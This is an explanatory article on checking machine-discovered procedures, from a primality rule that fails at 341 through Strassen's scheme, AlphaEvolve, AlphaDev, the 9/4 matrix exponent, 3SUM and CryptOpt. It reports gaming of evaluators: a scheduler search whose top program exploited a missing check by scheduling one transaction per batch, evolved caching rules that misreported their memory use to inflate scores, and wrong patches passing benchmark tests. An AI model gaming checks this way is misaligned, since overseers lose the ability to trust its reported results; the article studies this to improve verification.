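# Verifying machine-discovered problem-solving procedures beyond their training tasks

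## What it means for a discovered procedure to be sound

A procedure is a method that takes any problem of some class and returns an answer. Examples include sorting algorithms, rules of thumb for loading a lorry, the update rule by which a neural network learns from its errors, and the pattern of steps a language model goes through on a mathematics question. Until recently, people wrote nearly all procedures. Machines now find many of them, mostly by generating candidates, scoring each one on a finite set of problems (the training tasks), and keeping those that score best. The program or model that does the scoring is the evaluator.

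A high score shows that a procedure works on the training tasks, but its users may also need it to be sound or general. A specification is an exact statement of what a procedure must do and on which inputs. A procedure is sound if it meets its specification on every one of those inputs, including the ones nobody has tried. It is general if it still works on kinds of task that differ from the training tasks. A method for multiplying 4×4 matrices can be sound but useless for anything else, while a learning rule can do well across dozens of video games without being sound, because nobody has an exact specification of good learning.

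### Three routes to a procedure

Meta-learning trains over many tasks to learn a way of learning. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) formally describe its two nested loops in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The inner loop adapts a learner to one task from a few examples. The outer loop measures the adapted learner's performance on that task's test data, then adjusts the knowledge shared by all the tasks so that the next adaptation goes better. Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, used such an outer loop to find a rule for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. A neural network, random at first, determined how a large population of agents updated themselves, and the outer loop changed that network to improve the agents' performance.

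Policy optimisation trains an existing model's policy, which is whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, that action is the next piece of text. Training samples several attempts at a question, checks each final answer automatically, and makes the successful attempts more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the usual name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to a 2024 training recipe called Tülu 3. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 attempts per question and used GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against the others in its group. The reward covered the final answer and the layout of the response, but not the reasoning in between. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The learned strategy is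 spread across the model's weights, so there is no code for it that anyone could read.

Program search does produce code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. A language model proposes edits, an evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and the promising ones go into a database from which the next round of edits starts. Google has used the results to schedule work in its data centres. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, dates the approach to 2023–24 and its first production use to 2025. Luck plays a large part. The survey notes that only 4 of 140 independent runs of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, reached its well-known result on cap sets (large sets of points with no three in a line).

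### Three things "it works" can mean

The strictest standard, which suits exact algorithms, is a correct answer on every input. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and this result is useful only if the method gives the exact product for every pair of such matrices.

Many procedures are useful without finding the best answer, provided that they never miss it by much. Such a procedure is sound if it stays within a stated bound on every input. For example, one rule for packing items into as few bins as possible is to put each item into the first bin with room. The contents of any two bins it uses must add up to more than one full bin, since otherwise the items in the later bin would have gone into the earlier one. So the bins are more than half full on average, and the rule always uses fewer than twice the smallest possible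 number, though the packing may still be mediocre.

Learning rules can usually meet only a weaker standard, which is to do better on average over a stated class of tasks. Calling a rule better means little without naming the class, because the best rule can change from one task to another. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used 106 recorded workloads to test 17 rules for deciding what a full cache should discard, and no rule was best on even half of the workloads.

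An average also lapses when the tasks change. The name for such a change between training and testing is distribution shift, and it can be brutal. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, cite experiments in which transformers, the networks behind language models, answered fresh logic problems perfectly when these came from the training distribution and fell to chance on problems from another one. They also give the exact relation between the average standard and the strict one. Write loss(x) for the expected error on input x. Then

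- average loss under a distribution μ = the mean of loss(x) when μ supplies x
- worst-case loss = the largest loss(x) over all x

If μ can be any distribution, the worst average loss equals the worst-case loss, because one distribution puts all its weight on the worst input. A procedure is therefore correct under every possible distribution shift exactly when it is correct on every input.

György and colleagues conclude that systems meant to reason deductively should aim at the strict standard, and that good average benchmark scores are never enough to meet it. They argue that reasoning has clear rules, so a well-posed question has a definite set of correct answers. They concede that in image or speech recognition, where only data defines the right answer, no method can be guaranteed to work on all new inputs. The argument seems right for arithmetic and formal logic, but it is harder to apply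 to a caching rule or a learning rule, where there is no definite answer to check against.

### A primality rule that works up to 340

Suppose a program search has to find a test for prime numbers. The specification requires the test to take any whole number n of 2 or more and answer "prime" exactly when n has no divisors except 1 and itself. The evaluator runs each candidate on every n from 2 to 340 (68 primes and 271 composites) and counts the right answers.

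One candidate procedure is the rule "call n prime if n divides 2^n − 2". For n = 7, 2^n − 2 is 126, which is 7 × 18, so the rule returns "prime". For n = 9, it is 510, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 9, so the rule returns "composite".

The rule never rejects a prime, because every prime p divides 2^p − 2. Expanding 2^p as (1 + 1)^p gives a sum whose first and last terms are both 1. Each term in between is a binomial coefficient, p! / (k! (p − k)!), with k from 1 to p − 1. The prime p divides the numerator but not the denominator, which is a product of numbers smaller than p. So p divides every middle term, and therefore their sum, 2^p − 2. This is a special case of Fermat's little theorem.

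The argument doesn't cover composite numbers, so a composite n could also divide 2^n − 2. The first that does is 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2^340 by 341 also leaves remainder 1, because 2^340 = (2^10)^34, so dividing 2^341 by 341 leaves remainder 2. Therefore 341 divides 2^341 − 2, and the rule wrongly classifies 341 as prime.

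On the training tasks the rule scores 339 out of 339. A correct program that tries every possible divisor also scores 339, so the search cannot use the score to choose it over the rule. A bonus for speed on long numbers would favor the incorrect rule, because for a number of 100 digits the rule needs a few hundred squarings, while trying divisors one by one can take around 10^50 steps.

Past 340 the mistakes are rare. By the count in OEIS's *A055550*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the rule accepts 3 odd composites below 1,000, 245 below a million and 5,597 below a billion. OEIS's *A392813* adds 2 even ones below a million and 20 below a billion. That makes 247 wrong answers in the first million numbers, so the rule is right on 99.975% of them, and on a larger share still of the first billion. But the mistakes never run out. Whenever the rule wrongly accepts n,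 it also wrongly accepts 2^n − 1. (If n divides 2^n − 2, then 2 raised to the power 2^n − 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 2^n − 1, and 2^n − 1 is composite whenever n is.)

Whether the rule "works" depends on the standard. It is not a correct primality test, because it labels some composite numbers prime. However, its answer "composite" is always right, and it classifies random numbers below a million very accurately.

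### Why a high score does not pick out one procedure

A yes-or-no procedure that is right on every number from 2 to 340 can still give any answers on the 660 numbers from 341 to 1,000. There are 2^660 possible sets of answers for those numbers, all with the same perfect training score, and only one is correct. Most of the wrong sets would never come from a program that a search writes, but plenty of short, sensible-looking programs are wrong somewhere in that range.

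György and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about learning from random examples. Suppose two rules disagree on only a small fraction q of inputs. Any learner given fewer than 1/(2q) examples has, for at least one of the rules, at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify it. If no example lands where the rules disagree, the data are the same whichever rule produced them. They illustrate this with two programs that compare a pair of m-digit binary numbers. One answers yes when the left number is greater than or equal to the right, the other only when it is strictly greater. The programs differ only when the numbers are equal, which has probability 2^−m for random numbers. At 50 digits, a learner would need more than 500 trillion random examples. A programmer who suspected the problem could tell the programs apart by testing one pair of equal numbers.

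Automated program repair, where software searches for a patch that makes a faulty program pass its tests, suggests that wrong candidates are common in practice. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes the given tests and "correct" if it meets the requirement. They report an analysis of two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the search stopped at an early plausible patch, enlarging the space of candidates led to fewer correct repairs. These ratios probably don't carry over to modern language models, which propose better candidates than those older tools.

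A held-out test, made up of problems kept away from training and from every choice made during the search, catches a procedure that merely memorised its training tasks. But if the held-out problems resemble the training problems, candidates that differ only on other kinds of problems will still score the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this situation underspecification, where one training pipeline can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. Its examples, from medical imaging to genomics, show such models behaving very differently once in use.

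All this assumes that the evaluator measures what the specification asks for, but often it measures something similar instead. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran program searches for a scheduler that would process three batches of 100 transactions as fast as possible. The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it included all 100. The top-scoring program scheduled only one transaction per batch, passed the validity check and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions scored 4,386. Only two of the forty runs of that search method exploited the missing check, so a study with one or two runs would probably not have revealed it.

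Dwivedula and colleagues ran into both problems while evolving caching rules. One was a gap between evaluator and specification. Several evolved rules, including the best-scoring one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored object but used up to 40, so the simulator let in more objects than the cache could hold, and the hit rate rose. The other was an ordinary untested input. In a separate experiment, one rule out of ten tried to free the same memory twice, a bug that can crash a program, and no test triggered it.

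Policy optimisation reinforces whatever its evaluators accept, and those evaluators have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers mathematics checkers that reject a correct answer because of its format ("0.5" for "1/2"). It also covers an attack in which patches known to be wrong passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults.

### The kinds of evidence, applied to the primality rule

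A higher training score cannot close these gaps, so other evidence is needed. The main condition, as Wu and colleagues put it, is that an evaluation should separate the checks that influenced which candidate the search kept from the checks that came afterwards. The methods below differ in how much of the input space they cover and in what they assume.

| Kind of evidence | What it would show about the rule "n divides 2^n − 2" |
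|---|---|
| Proof | Fermat's little theorem establishes that the rule accepts every prime, and 341 rules out any proof that it rejects every composite. |
| Formal specification and proof checker | Software such as Lean would certify the theorem "every prime passes", and the user would be misled only if the specification left out the composites. |
| Statistical bound from a random sample | A sample of 1,000 numbers below a million would contain none of the 247 errors about 78 times in 100, and would then support the true claim that errors are rare. |
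| Test on unseen kinds of task | Numbers larger than any in training would expose three errors among the 659 from 341 to 999. |
| Analysis of the reward | A reward for right answers would favour the rule and a correct test equally, because the two agree on every training number. |
| Controlled experiment | Primes and composites matched for size would show that every error falls on a composite. |
| Wider benchmark | A run over every number below a million would give 99.975%, which a results table with one decimal place would print as 100.0%. |
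| Adversarial search | A deliberate hunt for failures, trying only composites from the smallest up, would reach 341 on its 272nd attempt. |
| Reading the procedure | Anyone who knows number theory would recognise Fermat's theorem run backwards, and would know that the converse is false. |
| Reports from use | People testing random large numbers might never meet an error, while an opponent free to choose the number could submit 341 on the first day. |

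## Proofs that a discovered algorithm is correct

The primality rule passed every test up to 340 but failed at 341. Some procedures, however, have a form so restricted that a fixed number of checks determines how they behave on every input, and passing those checks proves them correct. Algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) are the standard example.

### Strassen's seven products

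Let A and B be 2×2 matrices, with a12 the entry of A in row 1, column 2, and so on. The specification of their product C = AB is four formulas:

- c11 = a11b11 + a12b21
- c12 = a11b12 + a12b22
- c21 = a21b11 + a22b21
- c22 = a21b12 + a22b22

Computed directly, these take eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that needs seven:

- S1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- S2 = (a21 + a22)b11
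- S3 = a11(b12 − b22)
- S4 = a22(b21 − b11)
- S5 = (a11 + a12)b22
- S6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- S7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The scheme then sets c11 = S1 + S4 − S5 + S7, c12 = S3 + S5, c21 = S2 + S4 and c22 = S1 − S2 + S3 + S6.

Each S multiplies a combination of a's by a combination of b's, so every output expands into terms such as a12b21 with whole-number coefficients. Four a's and four b's make 16 possible terms, and four outputs make 64 coefficients. The specification requires eight of them to be 1 and the other 56 to be 0, which gives 64 equations. Here are the ones for c11:

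| | a11b11 | a11b22 | a12b21 | a12b22 | a22b11 | a22b21 | a22b22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −S5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is a11b11 + a12b21, as required. The other nine terms, such as a21b12, do not appear in these four products, so their coefficients are 0 as well. Three similar tables verify c12, c21 and c22. Two formulas with identical coefficients give the same value for any numbers, so the scheme is correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

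A program can do the same check by running the scheme. If A and B each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, only one of the 16 terms is non-zero, and the four outputs are that term's four coefficients. Sixteen such pairs of matrices therefore produce all 64 numbers. These tests are sufficient only because the scheme is known to be a fixed list of products of this form. A program with a conditional branch could pass all 16 and still fail on other inputs.

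### From one small scheme to every size

The expansion above never replaces ab by ba, so the entries in Strassen's scheme can themselves be matrices. Many familiar identities do need that replacement, and they can fail for matrices because the order of multiplication matters. For example, (x + y)(x − y) equals x² − y² for numbers because yx cancels xy, but this doesn't hold for matrices in general. In *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, Rybin also explains that such a scheme works at any size because it doesn't depend on swapping the order of multiplication.

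The scheme multiplies two 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Each of the seven block products is itself a 2×2 matrix multiplication, which the scheme does with seven multiplications of numbers, so the total is 49 instead of 64. If the scheme is correct for matrices of one size, it is correct for matrices of twice that size, so by induction it is correct for every power of two. Matrices of other sizes can be padded with rows and columns of zeros to the next power of two.

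Multiplying two matrices of size n = 2^L takes 7^L multiplications. For size 1,024, that is 282,475,249 instead of the standard method's 1,073,741,824. The additions change the total by only a constant factor, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) show in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. At depth k of the recursion there are 7^k matrix pairs, each needing about 4^(L−k) additions, and the sum of 7^k × 4^(L−k) over all depths is at most a fixed multiple of 7^L. The number of operations therefore grows as n^2.81, where 2.81 is log₂7 rounded up.

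*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) gives the general rule that an exact scheme for multiplying m×m matrices with R multiplications yields one for m^j×m^j matrices with R^j multiplications. A machine can therefore look for a faster algorithm for all sizes by searching for one finite table of coefficients.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, too many to check easily by hand but easy for a computer. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned them into a single-player game. The board starts as the table of 4,096 required coefficients. Each move chooses a combination of a's, a combination of b's and the outputs that will use their product, then subtracts that product's coefficients from the board. The number of moves is the number of multiplications. The game ends when every number on the board is 0, which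 means that all the equations hold, so any finished game gives an algorithm that has already been checked.

AlphaTensor multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the best earlier scheme used 80. It also found a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, but only in arithmetic modulo 2. A proof of correctness covers only the number system in which the equations were checked. Modulo 2, a coefficient of 2 counts as correct where the specification requires 0, but it would be an error for ordinary numbers.

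AlphaEvolve found its 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 complex matrices by evolving a numerical optimiser, and such optimisers return coefficients like 0.4999, which satisfy the equations only approximately. Recursion would multiply these errors, so Novikov and colleagues rounded the coefficients to whole and half numbers, and counted a scheme only if the rounded version was exact. Strassen's method applied twice takes 49 multiplications, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, so the new scheme saves one. Over five levels of recursion, at size 1,024, it takes 254,803,968 multiplications against 282,475,249, nearly 10% fewer.

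Outsiders could repeat the check without access to AlphaEvolve. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a contributor describes expanding the published formula with a computer algebra program and getting exactly the standard product. The same person began a proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). For a result of this kind, the Lean proof adds little, since anyone can redo the few thousand additions in software.

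### Thirteen runs that prove a sorting routine

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning to build short sorting routines in assembly, the language of individual processor instructions. It was rewarded for correct outputs on test inputs and for speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. Larger sorting functions call these routines very often, so saving even one instruction matters.

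Three 32-bit numbers can take 2^96 combinations of values, too many to test. But the routines only compare items and copy them, sometimes depending on the result of the last comparison. They never add items together or compare them with a constant. So the copies they make depend only on the order pattern of the input, meaning which items are smaller than, equal to or larger than which others. The inputs (7, 2, 9) and (50, −3, 51) share a pattern, so a routine copies items between the same positions for both. If it turns the first into (2, 7, 9), it must turn the second into (−3, 50, 51). Testing one input per pattern is therefore enough to verify the routine for all inputs.

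Three items have 13 patterns: six with all items different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. Four items have 75 patterns and five have 541. A computer can run the routine on all of these in well under a second, and if every output is sorted, the routine is correct for that number of items.

The patterns with ties are easy to forget, but the proof fails without them. For example, a routine for two items might copy (x, y) to the output if x < y and copy (y, x) if x > y. It sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly, so it would pass a test that used only distinct numbers. Given (5, 5), it makes neither copy, and the output registers keep their old contents.

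The argument depends on the code handling a fixed number of items and using only comparisons and copies, both of which are visible in the instruction list. A general sorting function, whose loops run longer on longer lists, has infinitely many input patterns, so no finite set of runs proves it correct without a further argument, such as induction on the length.

### A construction for infinitely many primes

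Many discovered procedures have no such shortcut, and someone has to find a proof. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For one problem, they turned a machine's result, at first a pattern seen on examples, into a theorem in Lean.

The problem concerns arithmetic modulo a prime p, which uses only the numbers 0 to p − 1. Three-dimensional space over these numbers has p³ points, and a line has p points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians look for the smallest such sets.

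The first step was the search. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that builds a Kakeya set for any prime, and the evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the relative sizes of the sets. Among the results was this one, for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Write g = (p − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it is 0 or the square of something modulo p. The set contains

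- every point (x, y, z) for which y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares,
- every point (0, y, z) for which y + z² is a square, and
- every point (0, y, 0).

The score shows that the sets were small for the primes tried. For every one of the infinitely many primes in question, a proof has to show that the set contains a line in every direction and establish its size.

The first half takes a little algebra. For a direction (1, a, b), take the line of points (x, y₀ + ax, z₀ + bx). The two quantities that must be squares on this line are x² + (a + b)x + (y₀ + g + z₀) and x² + (a − b)x + (y₀ + g − z₀). Choose y₀ and z₀ so that the constant terms equal ((a + b)/2)² and ((a − b)/2)². These two linear equations in y₀ and z₀ have a solution for every odd p. Both expressions are then perfect squares for every x, so the whole line lies in the set. The remaining directions have no x component.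 The third part of the set is itself a line in direction (0, 1, 0), and the points (0, 0, z) form a line in direction (0, 0, 1) inside the second part. For a direction (0, 1, b) with b not 0, the points (0, t, bt − 1/(4b)) form a line inside the second part, because y + z² equals (bt + 1/(4b))² there.

The second half is harder. Each of the p − 1 slices with x ≠ 0 contains ((p + 1)/2)² points, but in the slice x = 0 the three parts of the set overlap, and the overlap has to be counted. For this step, Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a proof and the formula (1/4)p³ + (7/8)p² − 1/8. They compared such formulas with the actual sizes of the sets at several primes. For p = 5 this can be done by hand. The four slices with x ≠ 0 have 9 points each and the slice x = 0 has 17, which makes 53, and the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125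 = 53.

Agreement at a few primes suggested that Deep Think's proof was right but could not prove that it was. In the third step, AlphaProof, another Google system, removed the doubt by turning the written proof into a formal one that Lean accepted. This was possible because the argument was long but elementary, mostly careful counting of overlaps, and Lean's library already contained every fact it needed.

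In four dimensions the method failed at two points. AlphaEvolve found a set of size (1/8)p⁴ + (19/32)p³ + (11/16)p² plus an error that grows at most like p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof linked the error to elliptic curves, a much deeper part of number theory, and AlphaProof could not handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and almost any list of small deviations is compatible with that bound on the error. So the mathematicians checked the proof by hand, and did the same in dimension 5.

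The theorems are modest, since the two leading terms match earlier work in all three dimensions and only the smaller terms improve or become explicit. On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think could not easily analyse them. The mathematicians simplified the construction by hand, which led to a better one and a proof.

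### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

Results from the autumn of 2026 are larger, and they needed proofs of both correctness and running time. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lower limit of all exponents t for which some algorithm multiplies any two n×n matrices with at most a constant times n^t arithmetic operations. Strassen's scheme shows that ω is below 2.81, and by 2026 the best upper bound was 2.371177.

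In early October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, written by an internal AI model, that ω is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the ideas in that release, describes the 13-page argument as non-constructive. The argument shows that fast schemes exist without writing one down, so at first there was no algorithm to run or test. The theorem is formalized in Lean, with ω defined through fixed sequences of arithmetic operations on complex numbers.

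Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied the missing algorithm at the end of October. It starts from a method, which Pass generalised from OpenAI's proof, for computing c + 1 polynomial products with c multiplications. To find the products of a polynomial A with each of P₁, …, P_(c+1), the method multiplies A by the c differences P_j − zP_(j+1), multiplies the j-th result by z^(j−1), and adds everything up. The middle terms cancel in pairs and leave AP₁ − z^c·AP_(c+1). If c is large enough, these two terms occupy separate ranges of powers of z, so AP₁ can be read off, and the c results then give the other products one after another.

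That alone saves nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomial. But there is an empty stretch of powers between the two pieces, and the scheme uses it to carry the middle part of one more product. The c multiplications now give c + 2 results. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain, and a series of further steps turns it into a scheme for matrices cut into v×v blocks, of exactly the kind Strassen's is. For each choice of c, Pass obtains every exponent above

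(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is about 2.367, just below the old record. At c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

The scheme encodes the extra product using a symbol ε, and the decoded answers are correct except for terms that contain ε. A standard interpolation method, due to Dario Bini, removes those terms. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* shows that an approximate scheme with r multiplications for size n yields an exact one for size n^k with at most (kD + 1)r^k multiplications, where D is a fixed number that depends on the scheme. The factor kD + 1 grows so much more slowly than r^k that it does not affect the exponent. Once the identity is exact, block recursion applies, and the correctness argument is the same as for seven products. Pass's theorem covers integer matrices of every size, with at most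 a constant times n^(9/4 + γ) integer operations for any γ > 0.

Other researchers re-proved the bound in different ways. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified OpenAI's proof and extended it to every field, meaning every number system with the four arithmetic operations. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) contains another proof, with a remark that it carries over to schemes with integer coefficients. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) adds that no combination of the ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. The theorem now rests on several arguments that people have worked through. This is useful because OpenAI withdrew three of its other manuscripts in October over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

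On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is also the minimum exponent. Any circuit (a fixed network of arithmetic operations) that multiplies two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Testing could not establish this, because the claim covers all possible algorithms, including those nobody has written. The 111-page proof works by contradiction. Kasanmascheff says it starts from a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into a single network, further than a proven limit on that task allows.

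The Lean proof covers only circuits without division, while the paper's theorem allows division, as Mediafax reported in *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. The difference is slight for real and complex numbers, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division cannot reduce the number of multiplications for problems of this type. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the proof also contains a lower bound for general Boolean circuits, which OpenAI had not announced. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s, but the Lean proof does not fully cover it. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts the lower bound for circuits without division that has passed a proof checker.

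None of this makes matrix multiplication faster on a computer. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because the constant in front of n^(9/4 + γ) is enormous. Quanta Magazine (2022) made the same point about the record-holding algorithms of that time, which beat Strassen's method only on extremely large matrices.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points of a network with n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped these methods up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers had come to assume that no algorithm could lower either exponent by a fixed amount, and had used that assumption as evidence that many other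 problems are hard.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it. Their algorithms solve 3SUM in at most a constant times n^1.9992 steps and APSP in at most a constant times n^2.9995, on integers whose size is bounded by a power of n. The algorithms use no randomness and are correct on every such input. Randomised versions for real numbers also never return a wrong answer, and only their running time depends on chance.

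Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, whose security was based on the assumption that a related problem was hard. The model instead found an algorithm that solves the problem faster. The session produced 16 million output tokens and had no human input. Anthropic passed the algorithm to the two researchers in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of its steps with known results, and derived further consequences.

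At its core is another small identity. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage considered two separate tasks: computing the nine products x_i·y_j of two lists of three numbers, and computing the sum p11q11 + p12q12 + p21q21 + p22q22. Done separately, they take 13 multiplications. Schönhage's identity takes ten but introduces some error terms. The check is again a comparison of coefficients. The four p's go into a 3×3 grid, filled out so that every column sums to zero, and the four q's go into another, filled out so that every row sums to zero. For each position (i, j), x_i plus the p-entry is multiplied by y_j plus the q-entry. The nine results are added up, and (x1 + x2 + x3)(y1 + y2 + y3) is subtracted. The x_i·y_j terms cancel and the mixed terms vanish because of the zero sums, leaving the sum of four products. The errors affect only the other nine outputs, and when the identity is applied recursively,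 setting some inputs to zero makes them harmless.

Recursion on this identity multiplies a tall, thin N×D matrix by a short, wide D×N one. The new idea is to compute only a chosen subset of the N² entries of the result and skip every branch of the recursion that none of them uses. Correctness follows from the identity, since the skipped branches don't affect the chosen entries. Bounding the running time takes a separate argument that counts the remaining branches. Each chosen entry requires one final multiplication that no other entry uses, but shares all its other multiplications with many entries. If at most N²/√D entries are chosen and N is at least D^18, about N²/D^(1/18) multiplications are enough, fewer than the N² entries in the full product.

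Known reductions then extend the saving to 3SUM and APSP. A reduction translates one problem into another, and researchers had built these to argue that problems were hard. The algorithm for an intermediate problem, deciding whether a network with weighted links has a triangle of total weight zero, takes n^2.9983 steps, a saving of 0.0017 in the exponent. The reduction from 3SUM keeps half of that saving and the reduction from APSP keeps a third, which gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

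These savings show that a proven improvement in running time can have no practical use. Even if the new method had no overhead, an improvement of n^0.0008 would reach a factor of two only when n is 2^1250, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams acknowledge that the method's hidden constants are enormous. No computer will ever run an input large enough for the algorithm to be faster, so no experiment could have shown the improvement.

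After the paper was complete, Anthropic used an internal model to prove the main results in Lean. The formal proofs cover the zero-weight triangle algorithm, 3SUM, APSP (with a slightly better exponent, 2.99942) and a version for larger groups of points. They also include every lemma and earlier result that these theorems rely on, so other people's older reductions are now machine-checked too. The results listed as proved do not include the versions for real numbers.

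### Search with the proof built in

In all these cases the search came first and the proof afterwards, sometimes with weeks of expert work in between. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues published in 2023, automates the proof. It produces assembly code for the arithmetic behind encryption, such as multiplication modulo a very large prime. This code has to be fast, and a rare wrong result can leak a secret key. Random testing is weak protection because one multiplication for the widely used Curve25519 takes more than 500 bits of input.

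CryptOpt starts with a program that already has a formal proof from a framework called Fiat Cryptography. It translates the program into assembly, then makes random changes, such as reordering instructions or replacing one with another that should have the same effect. It times each variant on the actual processor and keeps the faster one. The search doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the resulting assembly has to pass an equivalence checker.

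The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. Each register holds an expression in the inputs, such as x + x in one program and "x shifted left by one bit" in the other. The checker rewrites both expressions into a standard form, here 2x, and accepts the assembly only if the two programs have the same expression for every output. The code has no loops or branches, so a single symbolic run covers all inputs. Sometimes the checker fails to recognise two expressions as equal and rejects a correct program, which loses some speed but does no harm. Accepting a wrong program would be dangerous, so Kuepper and colleagues proved that the checker never does this, using Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Readers still have to trust the statement of the theorem, which refers to the original program and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

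The resulting code was significantly faster than code from the standard compilers GCC and Clang. For Curve25519 and the curve that Bitcoin uses, it was the fastest known on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors. These speeds were measured on particular chips, and a new processor calls for a new search, but the proof of correctness holds on any chip that executes the instructions as described.

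## Specifications and proof checkers

A proof shows that a procedure meets a formal specification. If the specification is wrong, the code can fail even though the proof is valid. For example, the code could fail if CryptOpt's description of the processor contained an error. People can also make mistakes when they translate an informal requirement into a formal specification, and the proof checker can have bugs.

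### A sorting specification that the empty list meets

Suppose a program search has to write a sorting routine, and the specification requires only that no item in the output is larger than the item after it. The program "return the empty list" meets this specification because an empty list has no items to be out of order, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of this in a line or two. The program is also faster than any real sorting routine, so a search that rewards speed among proved programs would pick it.

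Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list, but a program can still return a row of zeros. Requiring the same values instead, without counting them, lets a program turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Both requirements together still let [1, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 2]. The repaired specification has two clauses:

- the output is in order, and
- the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs in it exactly as often as in the input.

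A sorting specification can require that the output be in order and that it contain the same values as the input, in the same quantities. For numbers, these two clauses allow only one correct output per input. Two lists that satisfy them must start with the same smallest value, and once that value is removed from both, the same holds for what remains, so the lists are identical. Records can have more than one correct output. If a program sorts customers by age, two 40-year-olds can come out in either order, and a user who needs them to keep their original order has to add a third clause. Neither of the first two clauses limits running time, so a very slow routine also satisfies them.

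*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of a specification as a pair (P, Q), where the precondition P states which inputs the specification covers and the postcondition Q relates each of those inputs to its output. A program is correct if, on every input that satisfies P, it stops and returns an output that satisfies Q. Without the requirement to stop, a program that ran forever would count as correct, because it never returns a wrong answer.

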